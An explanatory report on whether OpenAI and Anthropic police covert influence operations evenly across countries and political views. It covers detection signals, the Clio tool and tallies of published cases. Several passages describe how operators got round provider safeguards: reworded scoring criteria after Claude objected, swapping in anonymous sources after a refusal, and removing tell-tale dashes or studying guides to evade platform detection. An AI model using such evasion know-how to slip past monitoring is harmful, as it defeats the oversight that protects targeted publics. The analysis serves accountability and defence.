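# Political and national bias in how AI providers detect covert influence operations

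## How do AI providers police covert influence campaigns, and what would count as bias?

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who hide that they are behind it. Governments, political movements and firms hired by clients all run such operations. They usually use social media accounts in the names of invented citizens and websites that pose as news outlets. Many operators now use AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude to write posts, translate them and plan the campaign. AI providers, the companies that run these models as a service, search their own systems for the accounts involved, ban them, and describe some cases in published threat reports.

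Outsiders can check very little of how AI providers police influence campaigns. A provider's staff decide which political activity looks suspicious, and the public learns only of the cases they choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and refuse service to China and Iran, which raises the question of whether their enforcement falls harder on some countries or political views than the misconduct warrants. No public study has measured this directly. Researchers have done far more work on social media companies and on the political leanings of the models themselves, but applying those findings to how AI providers enforce their rules requires inference.

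### Deception, not opinion

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who do not reveal their true identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a wider definition, covering efforts to manipulate political, civic or public discourse with the intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". The word "typically" means the definition can include an operation that openly identifies itself but distorts the facts. OpenAI's wording would cover such an operation only if the people behind it hid their intentions. A shorter definition in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists methods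 instead: fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification.

In a hypothetical case, a city plans to sell its port to a foreign company. A dock worker who opposes the sale asks a chatbot to sharpen a letter to the local paper, and signs it. A marketing firm hired by a rival bidder asks the same chatbot for sixty letters from sixty invented dock workers. Every letter may make the same argument, and the argument may be correct. Only the firm has run an influence operation, and that would still be true if all sixty-one letters had supported the sale.

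Real operators can be just as indifferent to the opinion they push. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency whose network rewrote the same story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. Looking for one political view would not have exposed that network. Detection is also difficult when an operation borrows a view that many people sincerely hold. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes accounts, probably in China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate legitimate and objected to the covert manipulation of it. That principle is clear enough, but a reader can't tell from the text of a single comment about electricity bills whether it came from a covert operation.

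### What a provider can see

A social media platform usually first sees an operation once its posts are circulating. It can watch which accounts spread them and how the audience responds, but it doesn't see them being drafted. An AI provider does see the drafting, including the user's instructions and the model's output, along with account details such as how the owner registered and connected.

That can be direct evidence of intent, which platforms rarely get. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found a lone operator running a program named "fake_news_3.py" and writing that "no one knows the news is fake". In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write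 progress updates for their bosses. A provider may also see such evidence before anyone has posted anything, and so can stop a campaign before it has an audience.

After publication, the platform is better placed than the AI provider to observe an operation. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses visibility once an operation is live and then depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. It could not identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos. A single provider may also miss part of the production, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company knew had tried to make videos with other firms' tools, though it could not confirm which ones.

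This limit matters for any comparison between countries. A provider can police only the operations that use its services. If one government's propagandists run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, they won't appear in any provider's records, however even-handed the investigators are.

Google is both a platform owner, through YouTube, and an AI provider, through its Gemini models. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) noted that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations did not mention any campaign detected using the company's own generative AI. However, that was a single bulletin, and Google publishes other material about misuse of its models.

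### From lead to publication

An investigation starts with a lead. Anthropic uses automated classifiers, which scan activity for signs of a violation, and a threat intelligence team, which investigates coordinated abuse. Its September 2026 report describes how individual cases began. A research group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries tipped the company off about the Central African operation. Internal detection turned up a Turkish firm that was selling election manipulation in Malaysia. Staff found the LKM network while already investigating influence operations in the region. Each route can miss operations, since tips require outsiders to be watching and regional investigations cover only the regions the company chooses.

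Someone then has to review the lead and decide whether to investigate it further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text, modify code or create a website could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Honest users are probably most exposed to a reviewer's assumptions at this stage, and the public knows little about it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promises "clear review processes" but doesn't describe them.

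If the lead holds up, investigators look for related activity beyond the account. OpenAI's August 2026 case began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community supposedly based in Israel. OpenAI matched ChatGPT output to posts on five platforms, linked one of the users to a dozen Telegram channels, and examined the institute's website. Of 36 sampled articles credited to the institute's experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. An article on German politics referred to the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated.

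Attribution, the judgement about who runs or pays for an operation, is a separate step and often incomplete. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it could not determine how the operators there were related to the institute or to a few real people in Israel who may have represented it. Anthropic named LKM but could not confirm who its customers were. It also found that the Bangladeshi operation favoured the Awami League, now out of power, but found no proof that the party directed or funded it. So a threat report that names a country may establish where the users were without establishing whether their government was involved.

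A provider can ban an operation before it fully knows who is behind it, because the rules forbid the deception whoever pays for it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. A refusal by the model is a weaker safeguard. When Claude declined to name real people as militants for the Central African operation, the operator switched to anonymous sources.

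Providers also test those refusals before release. Anthropic reported that in simulated conversations of influence operations, one model responded appropriately 90% of the time and another 94%. These figures don't measure which accounts get banned, and Anthropic did not break them down by country or party.

Publication is the last step, and providers' public reports cover only part of their work. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both grade cases on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. OpenAI put the Burke Institute campaign at the low end of Category Three and considered it significant mainly because it was so elaborately constructed.

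Anthropic uses what it learns from each investigation to update its detection systems, which makes sense because banned operators tend to return. But if early investigations concentrated on certain countries, later detection could concentrate on them too, even if no one intended it.

### The rules, and the countries outside them

Anthropic bans fake personas and outlets that mislead people about who is speaking or how widely others share a view. It also bans hidden sponsorship of political messages, networks of sites that pose as independent but share a source, and building or selling tools for any of this. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies. These bans concern conduct, so an investigator can apply them without taking a view on the politics. But the policy also prohibits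 false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, and "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at particular groups. To enforce those rules, somebody has to judge the content of a political claim.

OpenAI bans political campaigning as well as deceit, impersonation and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every user, even if a person reviews each message, so a candidate who used ChatGPT to mass-produce openly signed emails would break the rules without deceiving anyone. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* dropped the company's broad ban on campaign and lobbying material but kept its prohibitions on deception and voter targeting. Counts of "political" bans at the two companies would therefore not be comparable.

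Both companies can also relax certain rules for approved government customers, so what counts as a violation depends partly on who the user is.

Some people's access depends on where they are. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* leaves out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela, and anyone who connects from an unlisted place risks a block or suspension. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that even customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while travelling in unsupported ones. Anthropic classes access from outside its supported regions as abuse of its platform. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cited legal, regulatory and security risks, and extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions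 such as China, wherever the organisation operates.

These bans make it easier to enforce the rules against some nationalities. A student in Tehran who polishes an essay with Claude breaks the rules just by using it, and so does an Iranian propaganda office. The provider can close either account without proving deception, but it has to show what an advertising agency in France did before closing that agency's account.

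The ban also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic counted VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and foreign phone numbers among the steps that three Iranian operators took to hide themselves. An Iranian with no part in an influence operation would need much the same tools to get access. Anthropic had far better evidence against these three operators, who repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation, but an investigator with less evidence might rely more on VPN use.

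### Four things "bias" could mean

Skew is a difference in enforcement between countries or viewpoints that differences in misconduct do not explain. It can enter at several points, and people who accuse a provider of bias may mean quite different failures.

One form of bias is that innocent accounts attract suspicion unequally. For example, a provider's systems might flag a translator in Lagos more often than a translator in Oslo who does the same honest political work. Legitimate users could then lose a tool and perhaps their livelihood. Innocent users can be hard to recognise because an operation may employ people it has fooled. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described a research centre under apparent Russian control whose Latin American staff seem not to have known whom they worked for. Under the country bans, a provider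 can also correctly close an honest Russian's account because of its location, but that closure is not evidence of an influence operation.

A provider can also fail by catching most of one government's real campaigns but few of another's. The second government can then keep using the provider's AI, and the people it targets go unprotected. This can happen even if the provider treats honest users everywhere fairly.

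Effort concerns where investigators look rather than what they conclude. A company may have many analysts who read Russian and none who read Amharic. Uneven effort can have good reasons, such as an approaching election or a record of past operations in a region, and becomes skew only when differences in misconduct do not justify it. But it tends to leave a larger share of operations undetected where analysts search less.

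Finally, a provider might detect and ban influence operations evenly but publish its findings unevenly. Readers would then get a false picture of who runs these operations, even though no account holder was treated unfairly. A policy of publishing the most novel cases could have this effect without any political motive.

Unequal totals cannot establish any of the four. Suppose operators in one country run 100 campaigns on a provider's service, operators in another run 20, and the provider catches 40% of each. It will ban 40 campaigns from the first country and 8 from the second, a ratio of five to one, even though it caught both at the same rate. Equal totals can also hide a skew. If the provider had caught 10 campaigns from each country, a campaign from the second would have been five times as likely to be caught. The totals also leave out how many of the banned users were innocent, how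 many hours investigators spent on each country, and how many cases the provider didn't publish. Comparing detection rates requires knowing how many campaigns operators in each country actually ran, and nobody knows that, including the provider.

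## Which signals do investigators use, and where can politics or nationality enter?

Providers publish more about the evidence against an operation than about what first drew their attention to it. Readers may learn that the users typed in Russian and connected through a VPN, but seldom whether the language prompted the investigation or only helped staff identify the users later. If a language can prompt an investigation, everyone who writes in it faces extra scrutiny, whereas far fewer people are affected if investigators consider language only after finding invented personas.

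### How investigations begin

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* lists four sources of leads: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and publicly available information. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic briefly described how it found each of nine influence operations. For some, it also described what it did afterwards to catch similar activity.

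| Operation | How Anthropic found it | New detection afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-run media operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Automated, based on its behaviour |
| LKM's fake news sites, run from France | Ongoing investigations in "the region" | New methods, based on its behaviour |
| Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Internal detections | Used recovered indicators against future misuse |
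| Four accounts feeding Russian state media | Internal detections | Not stated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Internal investigations | Not stated |
| Pro-Awami League fake news in Bangladesh | Internal investigations | Based on its behaviour |
| Network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Internal investigations | Not stated |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Based on its behaviour |
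| UAE-directed campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigations | Based on its behaviour |

Anthropic disclosed the original clue in only two of the nine cases, and both were tips. In the other seven, outsiders can't tell whether the first clue was nationality, political subject or behaviour. "Internal detections" probably means an automated alert, but the company doesn't explain what set it off, and an "internal investigation" could have started with almost anything.

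All Eyes on Wagner studies a Russian organisation, so its tips will mostly concern Russia and the places where Wagner works. This tip was good, and reporting by All Eyes on Wagner also confirmed the identities of people in the network.

Companies also pass leads to each other. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news websites. OpenAI investigated this user after a lead from Meta. Sharing leads makes it harder for a banned operator to move to another service, but it can also spread a skew between companies. If Meta searched harder for Russian networks than for others, OpenAI would receive more leads about Russians.

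Some tips may be malicious. In the same report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues had supposedly filed thousands of abusive reports against a dissident's posts on X. Other operators had supposedly forged US county court documents to get a social media company to remove something. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the reports, but X had restricted the dissident's account. These tactics targeted social media platforms, and an AI provider that accepts outside tips runs the same risk.

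### Automated detection and Clio

Classifiers usually examine one exchange at a time, so they are poor at finding operations whose requests each look harmless. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges, partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each exchange and then combines the summaries into a description of broader use for staff to review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) says investigators used this method alongside classifiers and a tool called Clio in cases that included an influence-for-hire business.

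Clio is the best documented of these tools, because Anthropic published a research paper on it, *Clio* (2024). Claude first extracts attributes such as topic and language from each conversation. Software then groups conversations with similar meanings, and Claude gives each group a title and summary that analysts can browse. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on its shorter post, also called *Clio* (2024).

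When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, Clio discards very small groups and hides individual users. For safety work, Anthropic switches off some of these protections so that a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated further, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

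Politics affected the search more directly before the 2024 US elections, when Anthropic had Claude select conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation. Clio then grouped these conversations, and staff reviewed the groups. Some groups led to closer review and bans. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules then prohibited even if people didn't hide their identity. This search covered people's conversations because they discussed American politics, and it would probably have missed an operation aimed at voters in another country, such as Malaysia. Anthropic says it has used Clio around other elections and major international events, but it doesn't name them or explain how it chose them.

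Clio does not support analysis by geography, which removes one way national bias could enter. But it does record language, which can be a proxy for country. Clio also excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

Anthropic published two main checks on Clio's accuracy. In the first, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into known categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was high across languages. This shows that Clio can identify what a conversation is about, but a propagandist and a campaign volunteer may both be writing about the same election, and the test does not show whether Clio can distinguish them.

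In the second check, Claude rated how concerning real conversations were on a scale of one to five. For each group of conversations, Anthropic compared the average rating with how often its existing classifiers had flagged that group. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreements were due to classifier errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés, perhaps because résumés contain personal details, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They had also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

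The comparison has a weakness because Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as correct. If Claude and the classifiers both overrated the risk of Persian-language political content, for example, their results would match and the comparison would not reveal the error. Anthropic did not report error rates by country or political side. It said that it takes no automated action based on Clio's groups alone, and that doing so would require more analysis and human oversight to ensure accuracy and fairness.

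### The evidence in three cases

Once a lead reaches a human investigator, the evidence becomes more varied. OpenAI used the name "Silver Lining Playbook" for a small set of accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Consulting. The emails invited state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. This was suspected social engineering, an attempt to manipulate particular people, rather than an influence operation, but OpenAI relied on the kinds of location clue that also appear in its influence cases. The users wrote in Chinese, worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and used VPNs. They also typed Simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas a Hong Kong firm would typically use Traditional ones.

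Investigators cannot use most of these clues to tell users in Hong Kong from users on the mainland. Both places are in the same time zone, and OpenAI supports neither, so a user in either would probably need a VPN. Only the simplified Chinese characters point to the mainland, but many people who grew up there now work in Hong Kong.

The contents of the requests are more suspicious. The users told ChatGPT to flatter each recipient, offer bonuses, stay vague about the work and move the conversation quickly to a video call. One asked for help installing software that swaps faces on live video. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged that some requests resembled ordinary recruitment. It inferred a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment" from the fake corporate identity and the users' interest in geopolitics. It found no sign that anyone had replied, and could not tell whether the users had sent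 the emails.

Apart from the fake company, nearly everything in this case might also be true of a real recruiter looking for policy experts. OpenAI's published evidence that the company was fake includes the mismatch between the characters and the address. This clue about nationality helped to establish the deception as well as the users' location.

OpenAI had much stronger evidence in the case it called "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report listed a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and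 OpenAI found that unusual phrase in posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards.

The user is unlikely to have been a journalist translating or summarising a leaked status report, because they had asked for help with the plan before the hashtag appeared. OpenAI also matched the name of a website in the user's reports to a site it had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. It could not verify some of the user's claims, including that 300 people worked on such operations in one province. But an investigator could establish the deception without knowing the user's nationality, which mattered mainly for attribution.

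In the Central African case, Anthropic had a tip about a Russian network before it examined the account. The user, a Russian speaker in Bangui, told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into news stories and to remove signs that a machine had written them. A local editor who resented France could make both requests in good faith. Other evidence is harder to explain innocently. The user forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and passed off foreign-directed scripts as the work of a Central African radio station. When Claude objected to the political weighting in a system for scoring the station's staff, the user gave the criteria neutral labels and kept the scoring.

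The tip may have determined whose account Anthropic examined, and a French contractor doing the same work might not have attracted one. But the ban did not have to depend on the account's politics, because the forgeries would have broken Anthropic's rules just as clearly if the station had supported France.

### What each signal can show

The table below separates what a signal shows by itself from what investigators may conclude after combining it with others.

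| Signal | What it shows by itself | Innocent users who share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alert on a political topic | Subject, sometimes opinion | Campaign staff, journalists, students |
| Outside tip | Only as much as the informant can support | Dissidents and rivals whom somebody reports falsely |
| Language of the prompts | Background, and weakly location | Diaspora, translators, language learners |
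| VPN use | A wish for privacy or a way round a block | Dissidents, travellers, residents of excluded countries |
| Working hours | A range of possible locations | Everyone in those time zones, and night workers elsewhere |
| Requested talking points | Opinion, or a client's opinion | Campaign staff, speechwriters, lobbyists |
| Requests to hide foreign or machine-like phrasing | A wish to sound like a native or human author | Non-native speakers, translators, students |
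| Match with public posts | Publication, and deception if the posts appear under invented names | Press officers, journalists, social media managers |
| Uploaded work reports | Knowledge of an operation, and possibly a part in it | Journalists and researchers with leaked documents |
| Statement about an employer | Affiliation, if true | Officials doing routine work, novelists |

Location clues become evidence of deception when they contradict what the user tells an audience. In the data-centre campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026, users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese while posing online as Americans from many backgrounds. OpenAI reported in August that promoters of the Burke Institute prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign of Russian from their comments. The same request would not be evidence of deception if it came from a Russian engineer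 in Berlin who wanted help with a cover letter signed in her own name.

This kind of contradiction is much easier to find when the operator is foreign. Someone deceiving their own compatriots writes in the local language, keeps local hours and may not need a VPN. The Kenyan operator Anthropic banned fitted this description, and Anthropic learned of the case from OpenAI. Relying heavily on location would therefore make domestic operations harder to catch than foreign ones. Among foreign operators, it would most affect those from countries the provider blocks.

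Vocabulary can also mislead. OpenAI linked some users in the second of its June 2026 cases to Chinese policing partly because they asked about petitioners, protests and "public opinion risk". One user came close to an admission when he called his own social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a discussion. The policing terms are weaker evidence, since a scholar of Chinese policing or a dissident documenting it would use them too. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably supported the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish who employed the users.

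Matches between generated text and public posts are useful because investigators can compare exact words. In a case involving Rybar, a Russian media network, a ChatGPT user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. A press officer who drafts posts for several openly affiliated accounts could produce a similar pattern, but none of the accounts that posted such comments in this case declared a connection to Rybar.

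Some checks hardly involve nationality. When OpenAI investigated the user whose activity Meta had reported, it looked up "Dr Manuel Godsin", the supposed author of many of the articles, who claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Neither Norway's national research database nor the university library had any record of him, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. An investigator could check an American or Kenyan byline the same way, though this would be easier in countries with good public records.

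### How past cases shape later detection

In five of the nine cases, Anthropic followed the ban with new detection based on the operation's behaviour. OpenAI also uses its findings to improve detection. In 2025 it caught a Russian operation, "Stop News", that had returned after a ban and was still supplying the same fake news outlets.

Investigators can rely less on familiar patterns when a country's operations have never been exposed. Analysts won't recognise the websites or slogans, and there are no earlier cases from that country to train a classifier on. If two operations are equally deceptive, the one that resembles an old case will be easier to find, and finding it adds another example of the same kind. Anthropic's nine cases do include operations by a French agency, a Kenyan marketer and officials of the United Arab Emirates, so its methods are not confined to the best-known adversaries.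 The public record doesn't show how often investigators found a new case because it resembled an older one.

How many innocent users a detector flags depends on which features it learns. Few innocent users will share a rare website address, but other features are much more common. In an operation that OpenAI thought might be Chinese, users asked for lists of common Tibetan names, and the company had seen operators in other cases collect names for fake accounts. Expectant Tibetan parents might make the same request. When OpenAI described the Rybar content as typical of Russian influence operations, it mentioned praise for Russia and criticism of Ukraine. A detector that learned to look for those views would also flag many people who have no connection to any operation.

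Anthropic says its new detectors are based on behaviour, which should reduce this risk. But legitimate activity can involve the same behaviour. The Kenyan operator used an identical template to promote retail brands, so a detector built around the template might also flag ordinary marketing. In surveillance cases from the same report, Anthropic listed Chinese state-security vocabulary among its indicators and noted that a commercial VPN server appeared in two of the cases, though unrelated customers may use the same server. The company did not say whether either clue could prompt a review without other evidence.

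### What providers keep secret

Providers do not publish the weight each signal carries, the threshold at which an alert reaches a human, or the full list of features that can trigger a review. Anthropic has disclosed more of this than most providers for one tool, including the instructions Claude followed to select election conversations for Clio and rate how concerning conversations were. It has not published the equivalent for the detectors it built after the nine influence cases. OpenAI's threat reports list the evidence against particular users, but not how many other users had the same combination of language, active hours and VPN and turned out to be innocent.

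Some of this secrecy is justified because operators study how companies catch them. After people began to treat the long dash as a sign of machine-written text, several operators that OpenAI banned removed it from their posts or asked ChatGPT to leave it out. Users in the data-centre campaign uploaded a report on how to avoid Facebook's detection of coordinated accounts. If companies published their thresholds, such operators could work out how much they could do before anyone looked.

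A provider could publish data on its errors, such as how often reviewers cleared flagged accounts in each major language, without revealing what triggered the flags. Without such figures, outsiders can see that investigators use language and location, but not how much these signals affect who is investigated.

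## Whose operations appear in the published threat reports?

Providers don't publish error rates, so outsiders have to judge them largely by the cases they choose to describe. In the tally below, Russia, China and Iran account for 12 of the 14 influence operations OpenAI reported, but only 3 of the 9 Anthropic reported.

### Counting the cases

The tally covers five reports from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The earliest, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), described five operations. OpenAI's other four reports date from 2026, and the latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is from October. Anthropic's nine cases come from its September 2026 report.

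The tally counts each operation once if a company described it under a separate heading. An operation's origin is the place where its operators worked or, if they worked abroad for a government, that government's country. The tally leaves out scams, cyberattacks, surveillance and OpenAI's "Silver Lining Playbook" recruitment case. It also leaves out OpenAI's reports published between August 2024 and October 2025 and Anthropic's reports published in 2025. The omitted reports include Russian, Chinese and Philippine operations and a commercial influence network, so the totals below are a sample, and the full record would give somewhat different shares.

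OpenAI's 14 cases are:

| Date | Operation | Origin | Kind of actor | Audience or target | Political side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | Not named | Ukraine, Moldova, Baltic states, US | Comments on the war in Ukraine |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Known covert network | Readers in five European languages | Pro-Russian |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | People linked to law enforcement, according to Meta | Readers in East Asia and the West | Pro-Beijing |
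| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | State-linked media network | Foreign readers | Against the US and Israel |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel | Firm (STOIC) | North America, India | Pro-Israel; against India's ruling party |
| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others | Partly for hire | Argentina | For an arrested Russian "cult leader" |
| Feb 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Not named | Sub-Saharan Africa | Pro-Russian |
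| Feb 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | Media network (Rybar) | Several regions | Pro-Russian |
| Feb 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | China | Person linked to law enforcement | Japan's prime minister, dissidents | Pro-Beijing |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | Probably a firm with government clients | US, overseas Chinese | Against US data centres and Chinese dissidents |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | Not established | US, Taiwan and others | Against US tariffs and technology policy |
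| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Not established | US and Europe | Pro-Russian |
| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Operators behind a front research centre | Latin America | Against Ukraine |
| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Operators posing as journalists | News outlets | Geopolitical messaging |

Anthropic's nine cases are:

| Operation | Origin | Kind of actor | Audience or target | Political side |
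| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central African radio and news | Russia | State-directed | Central African Republic | Pro-Russian, pro-government |
| State-media newsrooms | Russia | Staff and contractors | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, worldwide | Pro-Kremlin |
| Three propaganda institutions | Iran | State-aligned | Iran and abroad | Pro-government |
| "Deadshot" | UAE | Government officials | UN, Europe, social media | Against the Muslim Brotherhood |
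| MEK network | No single country | Exiled opposition | Iranians at home and abroad | Against Iran's government and monarchists |
| Election platform | Turkey | Firm (BBS Bilisim) | Malaysia | For the prime minister |
| Fabricated news sites | France | Firm (LKM) | Six continents | Varied with the audience |
| Fake Bengali news | Bangladesh | Lone operator | Bangladesh | For the Awami League, now in opposition |
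| Batches of 50 tweets | Kenya | Lone marketer | Kenya | Pro-government |

Of the 23 operations, eight came from Russia, four from China, three from Iran and none from the United States. Only the Kenyan and Bangladeshi operations were purely domestic; one supported a government and the other an opposition party.

### What the counting rules hide

The Russian and Iranian share of Anthropic's cases depends heavily on how operations are counted. Anthropic grouped four Russian state-media operations under one heading and three Iranian ones under another. Counting each operation separately would turn the nine cases into 14, eight of them Russian or Iranian. The share would rise from a third to more than half, even though Anthropic had banned the same accounts.

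China's absence from Anthropic's influence chapter is also partly due to labeling. Anthropic reported at least four Chinese cases in the same document but put them in its chapter on surveillance. In one, a user tracking Uyghurs in Syria also planned mass reporting and bot amplification against Uyghur journalists abroad. OpenAI treated much the same tactics as a covert influence operation when it described China's "cyber special operations". A reader who compares only the influence chapters would wrongly conclude that OpenAI finds Chinese operators and Anthropic doesn't.

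Some cases from friendlier countries are missing for the same reason. Anthropic's surveillance chapter includes a commercial platform that the company connected to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Its user had Claude write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics and was preparing more than 255 synthetic accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that the user had deployed them.

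Even the line between a state and a firm can be unclear. OpenAI thought that the people behind the data-centre comments probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. Researchers could reasonably classify that operation as either state or commercial.

### Why the two companies' lists differ

Country bans can't explain why OpenAI reported four Chinese influence operations and Anthropic none, since both companies block users in China. The bans may still affect how many operations each company reports. They should keep some operators away, particularly those with a domestic alternative. The Chinese "cyber special operations", for example, relied partly on DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. But the bans may also make the remaining operators easier to detect, because they have to disguise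 their location, which gives investigators another clue.

The two companies may also attract different kinds of users. Several of Anthropic's cases relied heavily on software. The Turkish firm used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts. The Bangladeshi operator called Claude from his own program, and the MEK network shared an AI agent with long-term memory. The operators in OpenAI's cases more often asked for comments, translations and polished reports to their superiors. If Claude attracts programmers, it may attract more firms that sell influence as a product. This is a guess from a small number of cases, and testing it would require user numbers by country, which neither company's threat reports include.

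OpenAI's June 2026 report gives more direct evidence of where the company looks. It describes a mission that includes stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from using AI to interfere covertly in democratic societies. A team with that mission will spend more time on Russia, China and Iran than on an American public relations firm.

Past research skews the selection of published cases in the same direction. In its 2024 report, OpenAI credited years of work by social media platforms and outside researchers, and three of its five cases involved networks that others had already named.

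OpenAI's choice of what to publish also seems to affect the share of operations from Russia, China and Iran. All five operations in its last three reports in the tally came from those countries, compared with seven of the nine in its two broader reports, from May 2024 and February 2026. The narrow recent reports therefore raise the share, but it was already high.

OpenAI has also found at least one operator who doesn't fit the pattern, the Kenyan marketer it reported to Anthropic, but none of its four 2026 reports in the tally describes that operator. OpenAI's enforcement is therefore broader than those reports suggest, though one example doesn't show by how much.

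### Operations on behalf of America's friends

Several of the operations that American providers exposed did not come from their government's adversaries. The clearest example is one that Anthropic traced to the United Arab Emirates, an American security partner. A single user maintained an AI persona named "Deadshot", with a standing instruction file that described an operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The UAE's government regards the Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, as a terrorist organisation.

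The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE, and compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic connected the work to UAE government officials with high confidence, partly because the instruction file named senior officials as its recipients. It could not confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended recipients.

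The MEK case is different because the operators opposed Iran, an American adversary. The MEK, whose political front is the National Council of Resistance of Iran, wants to replace the Iranian government. Its operators told an AI agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

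The operators also collected information from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, occupation, politics and arrest history, which could have endangered them. At least four of the operators worked for the Council's official media. Anthropic thought the operation was probably directed centrally but couldn't verify how much control the leadership had.

In these two cases, both from the same report, Anthropic banned Iranian state institutions and some of their most determined opponents, and described both as deceptive. One would expect this from a company enforcing a rule about conduct, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic looks equally hard for both sides' operations, since nobody knows how many either side ran.

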